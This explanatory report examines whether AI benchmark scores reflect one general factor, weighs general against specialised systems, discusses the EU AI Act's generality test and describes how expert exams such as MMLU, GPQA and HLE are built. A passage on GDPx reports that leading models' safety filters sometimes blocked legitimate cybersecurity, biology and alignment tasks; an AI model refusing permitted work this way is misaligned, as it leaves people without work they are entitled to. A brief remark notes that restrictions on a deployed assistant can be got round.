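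To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed how far each model scored above or below the line. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor but not most of it. Models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to do so on the others too.

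Krakauer's paper claims that every correlation between benchmarks was positive, but it is inconsistent about how many benchmarks it compared. The abstract reports 28 positive correlations among eight benchmarks, which is the correct number of pairs. The main text at one point attributes the 28 to six benchmarks, which can form only 15 pairs, and the chart shows 15. The conclusion is the same either way, but one of the 15 correlations, between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04.

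The title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a separate analysis of four benchmarks (the main five without GPQA) in four periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

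Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest while every company was building larger models in much the same way, then weakened as reasoning models arrived and companies began to specialise. The last figure can't support this, because it rests on only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. If the scores were random, it would explain roughly 60% on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a significance test. No second factor was significant in any analysis large enough to test.

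The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but it could happen without any specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of a common ability and an independent part with a variance of 1. If the common ability has a variance of 9 across the models, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the first of four components accounts for 92.5% of the variance in scores. If the next group of models is more alike, with a common-ability variance of only 3, the correlation drops to 0.75 and the share to 81%. The second period lasted about twice as long as the third and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. A narrower range of ability in the third period may therefore fully explain the fall.

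Krakauer also reports that, after subtracting the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five main benchmarks were negative, and infers that models gain in one kind of task at the expense of another. Most of this follows arithmetically from the subtraction. Because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights, a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one must be below zero on others. Five such remainders correlate at −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. It is more informative that MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests some difference between hard scientific reasoning and routine step-by-step work, although with 19 models it is tentative.

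### Size, shared data and preparation

Larger models also tend to score higher across benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The thesis uses a much larger sample of 4,395 open models, with scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include counting objects, spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Scores on this factor rose with model size, which explained 47% of the differences between models.

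Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and stretched the scale of the scores near the guessing level and near 100%, because progress slows there. On a two-choice task, for example, an improvement from 95% to 98% now counted for slightly more than one from 70% to 80%. With both changes, three large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

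Stretching the scale, rather than adjusting for model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns stretched the scale without adjusting for size, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with the adjustment. Kearns also ran a simpler test, subtracting the score expected from a model's size on each task and comparing what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the models' tendency to do well or badly across tasks remained.

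The three factors may partly represent levels of difficulty rather than three separate abilities. Kearns's method allows factors to correlate, and scores on all three rose with model size, each starting at a larger size than the one before. The first to rise covered simple tasks such as counting objects, and the last covered tasks with many steps.

The thesis contains better evidence that benchmark scores hold information about a model beyond its size. Kearns hid one task at a time, summarised each model by five numbers calculated from the other 18 tasks, and predicted the top fifth of scores on the hidden task from the lower four-fifths. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns's own factors. The difference between the last two was too small to rule out chance, but both predicted far better than size alone.

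Other common causes are harder to remove. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies optimise for benchmarks they know. A company that can afford to clean its text thoroughly will improve many scores at once, as will one that buys practice problems for every well-known exam. Many open models are adapted from the same few base models, so 591 or 4,395 models represent far fewer independent attempts. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names, but models with different names can have the same base model.

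The amount of computation a model uses on each question has a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's overall index at low reasoning effort and 58 at the maximum. An analyst who counted the two settings as separate test-takers would see a large difference in general ability between two copies of the same model.

### One deep ability or many trained skills

The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by Epoch AI, assumes that a single dimension summarizes benchmark scores well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they have not been tested on the same benchmark. The index combined 39 benchmarks at the time of the analysis below. It fits the scores well, but because it assumes a single dimension, a separate analysis is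 needed to measure how much that dimension leaves out.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis. The first component explained about half of the variance in scores, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. That share is smaller than in the other studies, but Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer games and tasks that require operating a computer. There are also more of them than Krakauer's five, which by itself lowers the share. The figure is approximate because many scores were missing and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models.

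A second component was on the borderline of statistical significance. Models with high scores on it did well at long tasks with tools, such as office work on a computer, but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

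Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, success at seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, and a model improves only when that ability does. In a "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, but developers pay for work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, as they did for the four editions of the imagined exam database. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on tool use did not make its models equally good at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world.

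If the general factor reflects a deep ability shared across subjects, a benchmark in any subject is a fair guide to the rest. But if it is contingent on developers paying to improve many subjects at once, a model may lag far behind in a subject that nobody has paid for, and its score on the general factor would not reveal the gap.

Transfer between subjects was uneven in the training experiments, which suggests that the truth lies between the two, as Thomson's theory allows. Epoch AI proposes another test: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and see whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

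### Six leaders on nine evaluations

The best model does not win every test, even if one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores. When Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, six different models led its nine evaluations.

| Evaluation | Area | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
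| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Knowledge without invented answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research physics | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 (Elo rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
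| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |

This is compatible with a strong general factor because the factor describes differences across the whole range of models, and the leaders occupy only a small part of that range. On the overall index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, while the best models with downloadable weights scored 32. The 26-point gap between the leader and those open models contributes far more to a general factor than the one-point gap between the top two.

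Suppose that any two evaluations correlate at 0.75, so that a quarter of the variance in each is specific to that evaluation. A model two standard deviations ahead of another on the general factor will score higher on about 99% of evaluations, but a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation reduces that to about 55%. If ten models were equal on the general factor, an average of about six of them would each lead at least one of nine evaluations, even though the same factor still separated all ten from much weaker models.

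Epoch AI describes the same effect of range in its own data. Across pairs of benchmarks, the median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.73. It was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 between categories, although a later passage on the same page reverses those two figures. Benchmarks that cover many years of models tend to show the highest correlations. One of these covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, and its rankings can disagree with those from other benchmarks.

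Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 even though its overall score of 46 was 12 points behind the best, so near-equality among the top models does not explain its lead. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which also involves working through tasks in a computer terminal, it scored 34% against GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Such uneven results on similar kinds of work suggest that Kimi is particularly strong at programming, whether because of its training data or the practice tasks its developers chose.

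The overall index is a good guide to which models belong in the leading group, but it poorly predicts which of them will be best at a particular job. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored one point higher than GPT-6 Astra overall but 11 points lower in research physics (61% to 72%).

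## Whether generality is a coherent and worthwhile aim

An overall index matters most to someone who wants one system for many kinds of work. Some researchers think this aim makes no sense, because no system could be general and humans are not general either. Others accept that it makes sense but would rather build many specialised systems.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The case against the very idea of a general system starts from a theorem about learning that David Wolpert published in 1996. He and William Macready proved a companion result about search and optimisation a year later. The argument runs as follows:

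1. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen.
2. A general system would have to do better than other systems over all possible problems.
3. Therefore no system is general.
4. People are no exception, since they do well only at the kinds of task that mattered to their ancestors.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. A learner has seen a thousand red mushrooms, all poisonous, and must now label two more red mushrooms as poisonous (P) or safe (S). There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of true labels. The table shows what share of the two labels each guess gets right.

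| Guess | World PP | World PS | World SP | World SS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| PS | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| SP | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| SS | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Any guess the learner makes about either mushroom is right in two of the four worlds. The thousand earlier mushrooms don't help, because their labels are the same in all four worlds. Averaged over those worlds, a learner that expects the next red mushroom to be safe does as well as one that expects it to be poisonous. Each additional unseen mushroom doubles the number of worlds without changing this result. With 20 unseen mushrooms there are 1,048,576 worlds, and every learner gets at least 15 labels right in about 2% of them.

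The average comes out this way because it counts all the worlds equally. In reality, mushrooms that look alike often belong to the same species. If world PP has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, guessing PP gets 80% of the labels right on average, and guessing SS gets only 20%. The theorem gives no reason to think the worlds are equally likely, and anyone who learns from experience assumes they are not.

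The argument's weak premise is that a general system must excel over all possible problems, which hardly anyone means when they call a system general. Breadth is always relative to a selection of tasks, and "general over the work that people do for pay" is a coherent aim even though "general over everything" is not. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because a program that only folds proteins has the same average performance over all possible problems as every other learner. Success depends on how well a learner fits its problems, and one learner can fit a wide range of them if they have enough structure in common.

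Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who has learned to add can add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without learning each sum separately.

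They also call Legg and Hutter's universal measure infeasible, arguing that no finite system could do well in every computable environment. That seems too harsh, because the measure is a scale with no pass mark, and an agent could score highly by doing well in the simple environments even if it failed in nearly all the others.

Their evidence about people comes partly from chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player in history, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. But this shows a limit on people's skill at a task, not on the range of tasks they can do. Under the 2021 measure by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, a system can be fully general even if it can only do tasks of modest difficulty. Their example of echolocation is better evidence because most people cannot do that kind of task at all,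 although some blind people learn to judge distances from the echo of a tongue click.

Goldfeder and colleagues are also right that people can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Storing an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no features would take 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144 million gigabytes. But only a rule with no pattern to exploit needs that much storage, and it is hard to think of a use for such a rule.

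### LeCun and Hassabis on the human brain

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the paper's four authors, had already made this case in public. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, the term means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only feels general to us. People are bad at chess, he said, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

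Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, and so able in principle to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, which can carry out any computation that a program can describe. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

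In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. They said this would hold even if the brain were approximately a Turing machine, which they doubted was obvious.

Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Running any program is also a much weaker ability than finding the right one from a few examples. Assuming "enough data" hides this difficulty, since a learner with enough data about the two red mushrooms would already know their labels. LeCun's standard is impossible to meet, so neither standard would help decide which of two systems is more general.

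Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can do or quickly learn a wide range of impressive things. They propose replacing the goal of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to surpass people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. That range is wider than in most definitions of AGI. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's view, and they leave open what counts as useful. They anticipate the charge that this is only semantics, and reply that a field whose goal is misnamed may settle for imitating people. This is a reasonable concern about AGI, but it doesn't show that breadth is the wrong aim.

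### Reasons to want one broad system

People cannot list in advance everything they will want a system to do. An office that buys a program to sort invoices needs another when a customer writes in Portuguese, and a third when the tax rules change. A broad system might handle all three tasks.

Dhar and colleagues argue on similar grounds that researchers should judge AI by its generality instead of its intelligence. They say that people disagree about what intelligence is, and that any fixed set of tasks chosen to represent it goes out of date as models master the tasks and people find new uses for the models. A tester who measures breadth can add the new tasks. Dhar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not reliably have higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Votes are an imperfect guide to usefulness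 too, so this shows only that the two tests don't measure the same thing. Their argument supports measuring breadth, but it doesn't favour building a single general model, since fifty specialised programs behind one menu would count as just as broad as one model that did the same fifty jobs equally well.

Choosing among specialists is itself a problem, however, when a question crosses subjects. Suppose a factory worker develops a rash and wants to know what caused it and whether the employer is liable. The answer takes some dermatology, some industrial chemistry and some employment law. Someone has to recognize that all three are relevant before consulting the specialists, and that requires broad knowledge of what each subject covers. Sending questions to the wrong specialist can cancel the specialists' advantage. If each specialist answers 95% of the questions in its own subject correctly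 and none of the others, and one question in ten goes to the wrong specialist, the overall success rate is 85.5%. A broad system that gets 85% right in every subject does almost as well, and nobody has to decide where to send each question.

Replacing many systems with one can also save money, but that depends on how often each task comes up. Suppose a broad model costs 1 cent per document and a specialised one costs 0.05 cents. A company that processes ten million receipts a year would save $95,000 by using a specialised model, which might well pay for building one. It would save $95 on a type of document it processes ten thousand times a year. Most organisations have a few very common tasks and many rare ones, and a broad model is likely to be cheaper for the rare ones even if it costs much more per use.

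### Reasons to prefer specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones wherever performance matters most. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes because its designers chose its data and architecture for that one problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. They also cite negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another because the tasks compete for its capacity or push its parameters in different directions.

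AlphaFold is strong evidence that a specialised system can be the best tool for a well-defined scientific problem. It is weaker evidence about work that people do mainly in words and symbols, where subjects have more in common. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on a mixture of six domains, they largely avoided losses in performance. Goldfeder and colleagues see models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters as an admission that uniform generality does not work. But such a model is still general to the person using it, so it is an example of both aims.

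Eric Drexler developed the idea of specialised systems as an alternative to AGI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected engineers to automate AI development step by step and produce a growing range of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a part. Because one of these services would be developing new ones, the collection could be general even though no single system in it was. Drexler called the collection Comprehensive AI Services and thought it could come to cover any task people want done without a single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them.

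Drexler thought this arrangement would be easier to keep safe, because people could limit what each service knows and how long it runs, and could use one service to check another. A program that only transcribes speech cannot help anyone write malicious code. Leading developers have since chosen instead to train one broad model and restrict it for each job with instructions, permissions and a choice of tools. These restrictions don't remove the model's other abilities. If someone gets around the restrictions on a customer-service assistant, the underlying model can still do everything it learned in training.

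A narrow system is easier to test than a broad one, but covering the same range of tasks with narrow systems doesn't reduce the total testing. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1% of cases of one kind of task needs about 300 random cases without a failure. Applying that standard to a broad system that handles a thousand kinds of task requires about 300,000 cases. A thousand specialised systems would need just as many, plus tests of how they work together. A buyer who needs only three of those systems would have far less to test. People may also use a broad system in ways that nobody thought to test, and no number of tests on the known uses will cover those.

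The strongest objections in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) concern the field's goals rather than product design. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn of "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that somebody will eventually have to make. For example, a hospital might buy a general assistant without deciding whether the assistant will write letters or help decide which patients need urgent care. The hospital then doesn't know what error rate to accept, and will have to work that out after staff have come to depend on the assistant. The paper also lists eight things that researchers mean by generality, including variety of tasks, variety of inputs and success on unfamiliar data, and notes that many papers never define the term.

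They also object to definitions based on economic value. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports they cite, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. By that standard, a narrow product could count as general intelligence if it were profitable enough.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals and to give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them. They admit they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would remove the difficulties. But they think people value AGI as a goal largely because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word attracts hype however carefully it is defined. This is a persuasive argument against one guiding goal for everyone, but a less persuasive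 one against treating breadth as one desirable property among several, alongside low cost and reliability. The unifying goal they suggest, to support and benefit human beings, is at least as vague as AGI.

### Who chooses the domains

Facts about AI alone cannot settle which domains a measure of generality should include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, made the choice unusually explicit. Their benchmark, published in November, is meant to measure "general agentic capabilities", which means success at long tasks where a model takes actions for itself. It covers eleven domains:

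- biology, chip design, hardware design and materials science
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI)

Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most advanced models earn a high return, so they think it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. OpenAI's older benchmark, GDPval, instead started from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, which include government and real estate.

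Even if the revenue is concentrated in this way, that fact wouldn't settle whether revenue should decide what counts as general. A minister who wants faster decisions on housing benefit could reasonably drop quantitative trading and put government back. The choice of domains could also change the results substantially. The best model scored 12% on GDPx. If a model averaged 12% over the eleven domains and scored 40% in each of the three missing ones, counting all fourteen equally would raise its average to 18%.

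The ranking also reflects what companies allow their models to do. Several leading models have safety filters that sometimes block requests about cybersecurity, biology or alignment. Kan and colleagues say these blocks lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they published a second ranking without those three domains. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in biology, which they attribute partly to weaker filters. Because a broad model can serve both vaccine researchers and would-be poisoners, its developer has to filter requests, and the filters can also block legitimate work.

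No model was equally good in every domain of GDPx. Claude Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and recursive self-improvement. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so the results in those domains can't yet show which model is better. GDPx compares broad models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a specialist would beat them.

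Definitions of AGI involve similar choices. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, a profile of human abilities or efficient learning, and economic definitions were inconclusive because evidence was lacking that AI had replaced enough labour. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for newer models. Regardless of those verdicts, whoever sets the definition can influence investment, contracts and regulation.

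### "Significant generality" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, makes generality a legal category. It places special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers have to document each model, publish a summary of its training content and adopt a policy on copyright. Of the five meanings of "general", the definition covers breadth, with a minimum standard of competence. It does not require a model to reason, perform evenly across tasks, or transfer what it learns.

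The Act contains no test of significant generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of required tasks is not feasible, and offer an indicator instead. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
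- It can generate language (as text or speech), or can turn text into images or video.

The amount of computation depends on a model's size and how much data it learned from. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, so a model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test what the finished model can do.

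The threshold partly reflects a policy choice. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines set it at 10²², a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explains that the draft relied on examples of smaller models from universities and non-profit groups, which it then judged unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. The Commission did not base the increase on any discovery about how much computation makes a model general.

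Large models that do only one thing are a good test of the definition. The guidelines discuss several, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Meets the indicator | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it does nothing else |
| Generates music from lyrics and other prompts | Yes | No, if it does nothing else |
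| Plays chess | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

The transcription model meets the indicator because it produces text and took enough computation to train. But the Commission adds that a model which meets the indicator without significant generality is not a general-purpose model, so the transcription model is excluded. Conversely, a model below the threshold is covered if it is competent at a wide enough range of tasks. The Commission classifies the transcription model correctly, but only by relying on "significant generality", the undefined phrase that the indicator was supposed to replace.

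Harder cases depend on how finely one divides tasks. The Commission accepts that models that turn text into images can be general-purpose because they produce varied pictures, but it treats making music as a narrow set of tasks, although songs vary widely too. It also states that a model for sharpening images meets the indicator, although the indicator strictly covers only images made from text. A large model trained only on law might summarise judgments, draft contracts and advise tenants, which a regulator could count as one subject or three distinct tasks.

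The threshold will also become outdated. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a model as capable as one at today's threshold would need only an eighth of the computation. More and more broad models would then fall below the threshold, and the law would cover them only by exception.

These distinctions now have financial consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the duties, including by fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July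 but did not change its definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The guidelines leave room for the Commission to use benchmarks in future. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) prepared one proposal, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, for the Commission's research service, though it is not official policy. According to a summary, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, testers would measure a model in four areas and combine the results into a single measure of generality. The areas are attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model that only transcribed speech would presumably do badly in most of them,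 however much computation went into it. But regulators would still have to choose the four areas, decide how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and pick the score at which generality becomes significant.

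## How broad expert exams are built and scored

Like regulators, people who set a multi-subject exam for AI decide which subjects to include and how much each one counts. They also need hundreds or thousands of questions that are hard, have a recorded correct answer and are easy for a computer to mark, and these requirements conflict with one another.

### From four options to ten

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. In the original test, the tester shows the model five solved examples and a new question, then takes as its answer whichever of the letters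 A to D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next.

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, about what a model would score if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other sets of questions, had the best score when the exam was released, at 48.9%. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored about 93%.

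That is above the 89.8% that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave for human experts, but no panel of experts sat the exam. The team estimated the figure from high human scores on the real exams behind some subjects and made educated guesses for the others. The answer key also contains mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that about 6.5% of the exam was faulty. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% were faulty. A model that scores 94% may beat one that scores 93% only because it happens to match more of the wrong answers in the key.

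For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues hired people who had a PhD, or were studying for one, to write new four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it with full use of the web, typically spending half an hour or more. Experts chose the official answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%. The main set has 448 questions. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 that experts generally got right and most outsiders got wrong.

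MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version of MMLU. The team ran eight fairly weak models on the original questions and removed those that more than four models answered correctly. They added problems from science websites and two existing collections, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, bringing most questions up to ten. Experts checked the answers, and another model was used to search for options marked wrong that were actually right. The exam has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Models write out their reasoning, and a program extracts the letter of their final answer.

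GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Fewer lucky guesses explain little of that drop. By the formula above, a model that scores 88.7% with four options knows 85% of the answers, and it would still score about 86% with ten options. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and options that are harder to rule out.

SuperGPQA (2025), by the research group M-A-P and staff at ByteDance, covers by far the most subjects, with 26,529 questions in 285 graduate disciplines. Experts chose material from textbooks and exercise sites, and paid annotators turned it into multiple-choice questions, most with nearly ten options. The team used several models' answers to find trivial or suspicious questions, which experts then reviewed.

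| Exam | Released | Questions | Subjects | Best score at launch | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908 | 57 | 49% (UnifiedQA) | 93% (o3, 2025) |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 | 3 | 39% (GPT-4) | 93% on Diamond (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,032 | 14 | 73% (GPT-4o) | 90% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| SuperGPQA | 2025 | 26,529 | 285 | 62% (DeepSeek-R1) | 74% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
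| HLE | 2025 | 2,500 | over 100 | 8.5% (DeepSeek-R1, text only) | 57% without tools, 65% with (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |

Alibaba's Qwen team published the two Gemini scores in early 2026, alongside its own model's scores. Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations.

### Seventy thousand attempts to defeat a model

The makers of HLE tried harder than those of the older exams to find questions that AI could not answer. HLE's makers were the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, was one of the supervisors. The fullest account of HLE is a paper that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors published in *Nature* in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

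Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to submit a question that a web search could not answer, along with its answer and a worked solution. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. Multiple-choice questions, which have at least five options, make up 24% of the exam, and the rest require a short, exact answer. About 14% of all questions include an image.

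A question went through four stages:

1. A contributor entered it on a website, where leading models tried to answer it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. An exact-answer question had to defeat all of them. A multiple-choice question could get through if one model answered it correctly, since that might be luck. The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions defeated the models.
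2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each surviving question and suggested improvements. About 6,000 candidates remained.
3. Organisers and trained experts approved the final questions. Some went into a public set and others into a private one, which the team keeps to check whether models have been fitted to the public questions.
4. After the release in early 2025, the team paid outsiders to report mistakes. It also looked for questions that models got right only with a search engine, and removed those that were easy to look up.

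According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs' official leaderboard page, the last stage cut the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500, even though spare questions replaced some of those removed. Scale Labs doesn't publish scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot use that set to check for contamination.

The 70,000 figure counts attempts, and a contributor could change a question and try again. The instructions encouraged contributors to revise a question, for example by adding more answer options, when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Retrying also increases the role of luck. If all the models happen to fail on one try in five, a contributor who submits five slightly different versions has a 67% chance that at least one gets through.

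### What the filter does to scores

The models used to filter questions were bound to do badly on the finished exam. Suppose contributors write 1,000 short-answer questions. A model always answers 500 of them correctly, gets another 200 right half the time and never gets the remaining 300 right, so it scores 60%. The organisers let it try each question once and keep only the ones it fails, which are the 300 it never gets right and about 100 of the 200 it sometimes does. With no change in its ability, the model then gets about 50 of the 400 questions on the new exam right, or 12.5%.

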